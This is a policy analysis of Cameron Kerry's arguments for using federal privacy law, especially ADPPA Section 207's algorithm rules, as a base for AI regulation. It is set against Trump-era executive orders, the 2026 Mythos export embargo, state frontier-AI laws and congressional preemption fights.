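That rule was easy to stop because it was never finished. Commerce had proposed detailed requirements in September 2024, but ARI notes that Biden left office before the department published a final version. Completed work was harder to undo, and CFR's *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the revocation itself had little substantive effect because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. Trump's order of January 23, 2025, mattered more. It began a 180-day review of everything done under the Biden order and gave OMB 60 days to revise its guidance.

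The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order because Commerce had set it up inside NIST under the department's own long-standing powers. Frazier's (2025) description of the revocation, in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier (the most advanced) models therefore proved too strong. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The national security memorandum also lasted more than sixteen months longer than the order, until Trump replaced it in June 2026. His version directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

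OMB's April 2025 revision, M-25-21, merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category. OMB kept the chief AI officers, testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, but removed the explicit duty to assess and reduce demographic disparities. A federal agency that screens résumés with AI must still test the program, but OMB no longer specifically tells it to check whether the program rejects women more often than men. Civil rights law still applies, but an agency that skips this check is less likely to notice a disparity.

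### The "full-stack" export order

Trump issued an order on AI exports alongside his AI Action Plan in July 2025. It offers government promotion abroad to groups of American companies that sell a "full-stack" package of computing power, data systems, models and applications. Kerry, commenting in Brookings, supported the aim of selling American AI and keeping allies from depending on China, but he objected to selling it as a package. Many governments want "sovereign AI", meaning control over the AI their countries rely on. Leading advocates of sovereign AI accept that they can't do without American technology altogether and hope to build their own in a few strategic areas. Such a country might want American chips but its own models. Kerry thought an "all-or-nothing sales pitch" would make these buyers more worried about dependence.

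The evidence since then is mixed. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reported that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. But this trend began before the export order, and Kerry did not show that the packaging sped it up. In June 2026, ten new partners, including the EU and Germany, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. This doesn't refute him, because signing its nonbinding declaration commits a country to far less than buying a full American stack.

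### State laws, frontier models and the accord

On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. The order does not itself override any state law, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) advised that these laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress steps in. ZwillGen also advised that the order exempts child safety protections. Kerry does not appear to have commented on this order.

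Six months later, the administration returned to the subject of Biden's lapsed reporting rule with an order of June 2, 2026, that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. Biden's rule required only reports on a model. Access to the model itself could reveal much more, but developers can refuse. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the basic structure of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. Tanner and colleagues point out in their briefing that the order gives NIST only a consultative role and does not specify what the government should test for during the access period.

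The voluntary approach broke down within two weeks. Another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, one of two new models from the AI developer Anthropic. Officials asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On June 12, the commerce secretary placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that covered every foreign country and every foreigner inside the United States.

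In January 2025, Kerry predicted that the Trump administration would want to keep advanced models from hostile countries. When it also kept them from allies, he wrote that it had "set fire to its own strategy" of exporting American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, reached a similar conclusion in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

Kerry compared the embargo with the Snowden affair of 2013, which he had dealt with as acting commerce secretary. After news broke that the National Security Agency was collecting international email traffic, President Obama assured Americans that the surveillance didn't apply to US citizens. That assurance alarmed people abroad, and some Europeans began looking for alternatives to American services. Kerry recalled that he annoyed the White House by insisting that the affair was damaging business. The administration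 eventually declassified documents and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and Kerry's article appeared the next day. The timing does little to weaken his argument that even a short embargo gives foreign buyers a reason to doubt their supply. The Snowden comparison fits less well, because surveillance made foreigners afraid to use American technology, while the embargo made them afraid of losing it.

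The episode also led Kerry to address the regulation of the largest models, which he had mostly passed over in 2023 and 2024. He called on Congress to replace the administration's "haphazard lurches" with law, starting with an organised and properly funded review of these models, followed by broader duties of care, transparency and privacy.

The administration has continued to make AI policy without a statute. On September 29, 2026, it announced another AI order and a voluntary accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

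Kerry does not appear to have commented on the accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also at Brookings, objected that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores it would not be breaking the law.

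## Can the US regulate AI without a comprehensive privacy law?

It already does in part. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models without waiting for a federal privacy law. Kerry argued in July 2023 that a privacy law was the best place for Congress to start, though he never claimed it was the only way to regulate AI. His reason was that the ADPPA already dealt with many of the AI systems most likely to affect individuals. This is a good argument about software that uses personal data to make decisions about people, but a gap in the bill would have left out most hiring.

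### A starting point and a baseline

In *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, Kerry (2023) called comprehensive privacy legislation "a starting point" and wrote that the ADPPA's provisions on algorithms could "create a baseline for AI regulation". He did not think privacy law could solve every problem AI raised. He had already recommended it for problems with competition and online content, and he admitted that critics could accuse him of offering the same solution to every problem.

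His argument was partly about timing. ChatGPT had prompted Washington to look for ways to act on AI, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was planning a series of forums with experts. The ADPPA had already been through years of hearings and negotiation. Kerry expected members to reintroduce it and thought they could use it to "get something done on AI issues". He also saw some consensus on what AI rules should contain, citing a 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which 73 mentioned transparency and 68 justice or fairness. Those guidelines set out general principles, and it is much harder to agree on specifics such as who must disclose what.

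Kerry relied on three provisions of the ADPPA. The first let companies collect and use personal data only where "necessary and proportionate" to providing a product or to another purpose listed in the bill. A weather app could use a phone's location for its forecast, but would need another permitted purpose to train a model that guessed its users' incomes. The second banned uses of personal data that discriminate by race, sex, religion or certain other traits. The third required companies to assess some of their algorithms and send the results to the FTC.

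Kerry had worked out most of this argument by February 2020, when Brookings published his *Protecting privacy in an AI-driven world*. He was warier then about covering discrimination, which he wrote was "not self-evidently a privacy issue" and would bring charged politics and several more congressional committees into an already complicated bill. He included it anyway, because software that discriminates does so by using personal attributes or stand-ins for them. He also dismissed consumers' supposed agreement to privacy policies as a "charade of consent" and argued that a new law should instead regulate what companies do with data.

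For important decisions, Kerry wanted companies to combine disclosure and risk assessment beforehand with audits and human review afterwards. He thought no single measure would be enough, because machine learning is hard to predict and reverse-engineer. MacCarthy writes in *A Thoughtful Discussion of Privacy Issues Raised by AI and Machine Learning* that Kerry had also helped lead a discussion with congressional staff, companies and advocacy groups about whether a privacy bill should cover AI at all. By 2023, there was a specific bill that Kerry wanted to amend.

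### What Section 207 required

Section 207 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) contained the bill's rules on algorithms. It would have required a "large data holder" that used an algorithm in a way that posed "a consequential risk of harm" to conduct an algorithmic impact assessment within two years of enactment and every year after that. The holder would have had to describe how the algorithm worked, its purpose, its input data (including any training data) and its outputs. The holder would also have had to explain why the algorithm was necessary and proportionate, and what it was doing to prevent harms such as unequal effects by race or sex.

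To count as a large data holder, a company needed annual revenue of at least $250 million, data on more than five million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. Kerry mentioned only the first two conditions, so his summary makes the group sound somewhat bigger than it was.

He also wrote that all other companies covered by the bill would have to complete a simpler "design evaluation". The bill required one only from a company that "knowingly develops" an algorithm for consequential decisions, a restriction Kerry noted later in the same article and called an anomaly. The requirement applied to developers of every size, so a large developer could have to complete both documents. The bill exempted small businesses from several duties, but not from those in Section 207.

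Companies had 30 days to send each finished document to the FTC. They had to show it to Congress on request but did not have to publish even a summary.

Kerry proposed six changes:

- **Define "consequential".** He wanted the definition of a covered algorithm to include the bill's own examples, such as housing, employment and health care, and a general phrase about effects on people's opportunities and well-being.
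- **Narrow the link to human decisions.** The bill covered software that "facilitates" a decision. Kerry preferred "a controlling factor", a phrase from a California bill, because almost any software could be said to facilitate something.
- **Cover users.** A company that "employs" an algorithm should evaluate it even if another company built it.
- **Measure results.** Large data holders should measure an algorithm's outputs before and after deployment, and design evaluations should cover expected outputs.
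- **Cite the AI RMF.** Companies and the FTC should use it for guidance, but following it should not be a safe harbor, meaning automatic protection from liability.
- **Tell the public.** Companies should disclose which decisions they make with algorithms, and the data and logic behind them. If a disclosure was false, the FTC could then pursue the company for deception.

Texas later created a safe harbor of the kind Kerry had advised against, as the Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* notes.

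### One hiring tool, three firms

Suppose a large job site builds a tool that ranks its members for openings. A start-up with 12 employees builds a rival tool and runs it for customers. One customer, a small recruitment agency with 400 registered nurses as clients, shows a hospital only the 20 that the tool ranks highest.

| Firm | Section 207 as the committee approved it | With Kerry's amendments |
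|---|---|---|
| Large job site that builds and uses its own tool | A design evaluation before launch and an impact assessment every year | Both documents, with outputs measured before and after launch, and a public explanation of the ranking |
| Start-up that builds a tool and runs it for others | A design evaluation before launch | A design evaluation that includes expected outputs and takes account of the firm's size |
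| Recruitment agency that uses the start-up's tool | No assessment or evaluation | Its own design evaluation, as far as it can get the information, and a public explanation of how it uses the tool |

The amendments would make the most difference at the agency. The start-up may have tested its tool on software engineers, and under the original text nobody would have to check how it ranked nurses. The table assumes that Kerry wanted to add "employs" to "knowingly develops". He did not say so outright, and if he meant to replace one with the other, the start-up might argue that it no longer had any obligations.

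Some companies could also use the phrase "a controlling factor" to avoid coverage, much as federal agencies can under OPM's reading of "principal basis". If the recruiters glanced at all 400 files, they could say people made the decision, even if they almost never overruled the ranking. So Kerry's version would cover more companies but fewer of their decisions.

A more serious problem is that neither version would apply to the retail chain with 5,000 résumés. The House Energy and Commerce Committee excluded "employee data" from the bill, including data a prospective employer collects from applicants solely for hiring. The bill covers the job site and the agency only because they are not the ones hiring. Its ban on discrimination is similarly limited because it protects the equal enjoyment of "goods or services", and a job is neither. Kerry said the definition should cover employment, but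 he did not mention the exclusion. Title VII would still apply to the chain's hiring.

### Privacy first, privacy only, or something else

R Street, a free-market think tank, agrees with Kerry that Congress should pass a privacy law before it regulates AI. Kerry cited R Street's Brandon Pugh among the witnesses who had urged a House subcommittee to take up the ADPPA. But Kerry and R Street differ on how much AI regulation the privacy law should include. Kerry would add to its algorithm rules, while R Street would leave most questions about AI until Congress can see which problems remain after the law passes.

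The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, also wants a federal privacy law but opposes special privacy rules for AI. If a lender misuses someone's medical history, the harm is the same whether a neural network or a clerk did it. This is a fair criticism of Section 207, which applied only to AI and techniques "of similar or greater complexity". A crude formula that rejects everyone with a gap in their work history could fall outside the section and still put mothers at a disadvantage. But such a formula is easy to inspect. A model trained on thousands of past decisions can find stand-ins for sex that nobody chose or noticed, which is a good reason to require more testing for the model.

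Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argued in 2024 that conventional privacy laws are not enough, because they give rights to individuals while AI also causes collective harm. If some shoppers let a store link their purchases to their medical records, the store can train a model to predict which of its other customers are pregnant. Those customers never consented, and they would be no better protected if the shoppers who did had read the policy more carefully. Kerry's proposal partly answers this objection, because impact assessments cover effects on whole groups and limits on data use apply regardless of consent. But the proposal does little about models trained on public web pages, because the ADPPA excluded most publicly available information.

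Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wants a dedicated regulator for digital companies. Such a regulator might help with provisions like Section 207, under which large companies across the economy would have sent the FTC assessments every year. The FTC would have needed staff with the time and skill to tell careful assessments from boilerplate. But a Congress that could not agree on a bill for the FTC to enforce would probably find it harder to agree on a new agency.

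### Harms that do not involve personal data

A privacy law can regulate an AI system only through the personal data the system uses. That includes many uses of AI, such as lending, tenant screening, targeted advertising and facial recognition. It does not include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, because a model needs no personal data to do so.

State laws on frontier AI address this second kind of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for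 a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a first among the states.

None of these laws depends on a federal privacy statute, and New York had no comprehensive privacy law when its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Legislatures can therefore regulate AI without passing a privacy law first. Kerry had not claimed that privacy law must come first, and his July 2026 proposal put a review of frontier models ahead of privacy.

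The state laws also do not protect the nurses. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A tool that ranks qualified women below men falls far below that threshold.

Congress could also regulate such tools without a privacy law. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, a House bill, would create individual rights concerning algorithms in a stand-alone statute. The best remaining reason to want a privacy law as well is that a bill about algorithms cannot easily limit how much data companies gather.

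### What happened to the bills

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the ADPPA got as far as it did because its sponsors had compromised on the two disputes that had blocked earlier bills: whether to preempt state privacy laws and whether to let individuals sue. Kerry had spent years on both issues. In *Bridging the gaps*, a June 2020 Brookings report, he and his colleagues complained that the two sides had taken "all-or-nothing positions" and proposed a middle ground.

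After Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with California against the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), Kerry wrote in Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* that the state's pride in its own law was an obstacle to a federal one. So he accepts some preemption of state privacy laws in return for strong federal protection. He does not appear to have said whether Congress should preempt state AI laws.

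The next attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, originally included a section on civil rights and algorithms much like the ADPPA's, but its drafters deleted it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 55 civil rights and privacy organizations asked the committee to delay its vote, and the vote never took place. Kerry had predicted in 2020 that some protection against algorithmic discrimination would be essential to passing a privacy law. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, so the outcome fits his prediction but does not prove it.

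The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, relies more on consumers to protect themselves. They could opt out of profiling that affects housing, health care or employment, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Companies could collect what was "reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclosed, so they could collect more by disclosing more purposes. At a hearing in June, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called this a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills, as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported. Even a Republican member, Cliff Bentz, said he often scrolled past privacy policies and clicked "yes". Kerry's 2020 complaint about a charade of consent applies to this bill too.

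The SECURE Data Act would also preempt more state law than the ADPPA would have. The ADPPA would have displaced state provisions "covered by" its own, while the new bill would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). The Supreme Court treated "covering" as the narrower term in a 1993 railroad case. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that Californians would lose the ability to make every data broker delete their information with one request. The bill also would not allow individuals to sue for violations.

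### The fight over state AI laws

Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws through Section 43201(c) of a 2025 budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats the moratorium as a sign of lasting pressure to centralize power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that it would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

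Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a compromise five-year moratorium on state AI rules and then turned against it. She said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed laws on children's safety and "an online privacy framework", according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The Senate then dropped the moratorium almost unanimously. Her reversal gives some unexpected support to Kerry's argument that privacy law is a useful base for AI rules, since she made it one of her conditions for preempting state rules.

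The White House tried again in March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development (Rijo, *Democrats win Congress*, 2026). In June, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws on AI development for only three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). This kind of preemption threatens a law like SB 53 more than a state rule on how employers use hiring software. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

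In July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In 2023, Kerry had listed both among the members who saw TikTok's data collection as part of a broader problem online. The bill let them start legislating on AI without settling the privacy dispute.

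Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Rijo concluded that this blocked Republican efforts at preemption for at least two years, but that Democrats could not write the rules alone, because President Trump keeps his veto and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and judged strong AI legislation much more likely now. Congresswoman Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, urged her party not to wait for the 2028 election.

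Pallone, who sponsored the ADPPA, is in line to chair the House committee that approved it. Bracy (2026) writes in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that federal privacy legislation could return to the committee's agenda. But the committee will have to resolve preemption for more states than it did in 2022. At the June hearing, the Republican chair of its privacy subcommittee counted 22 states with their own privacy laws.
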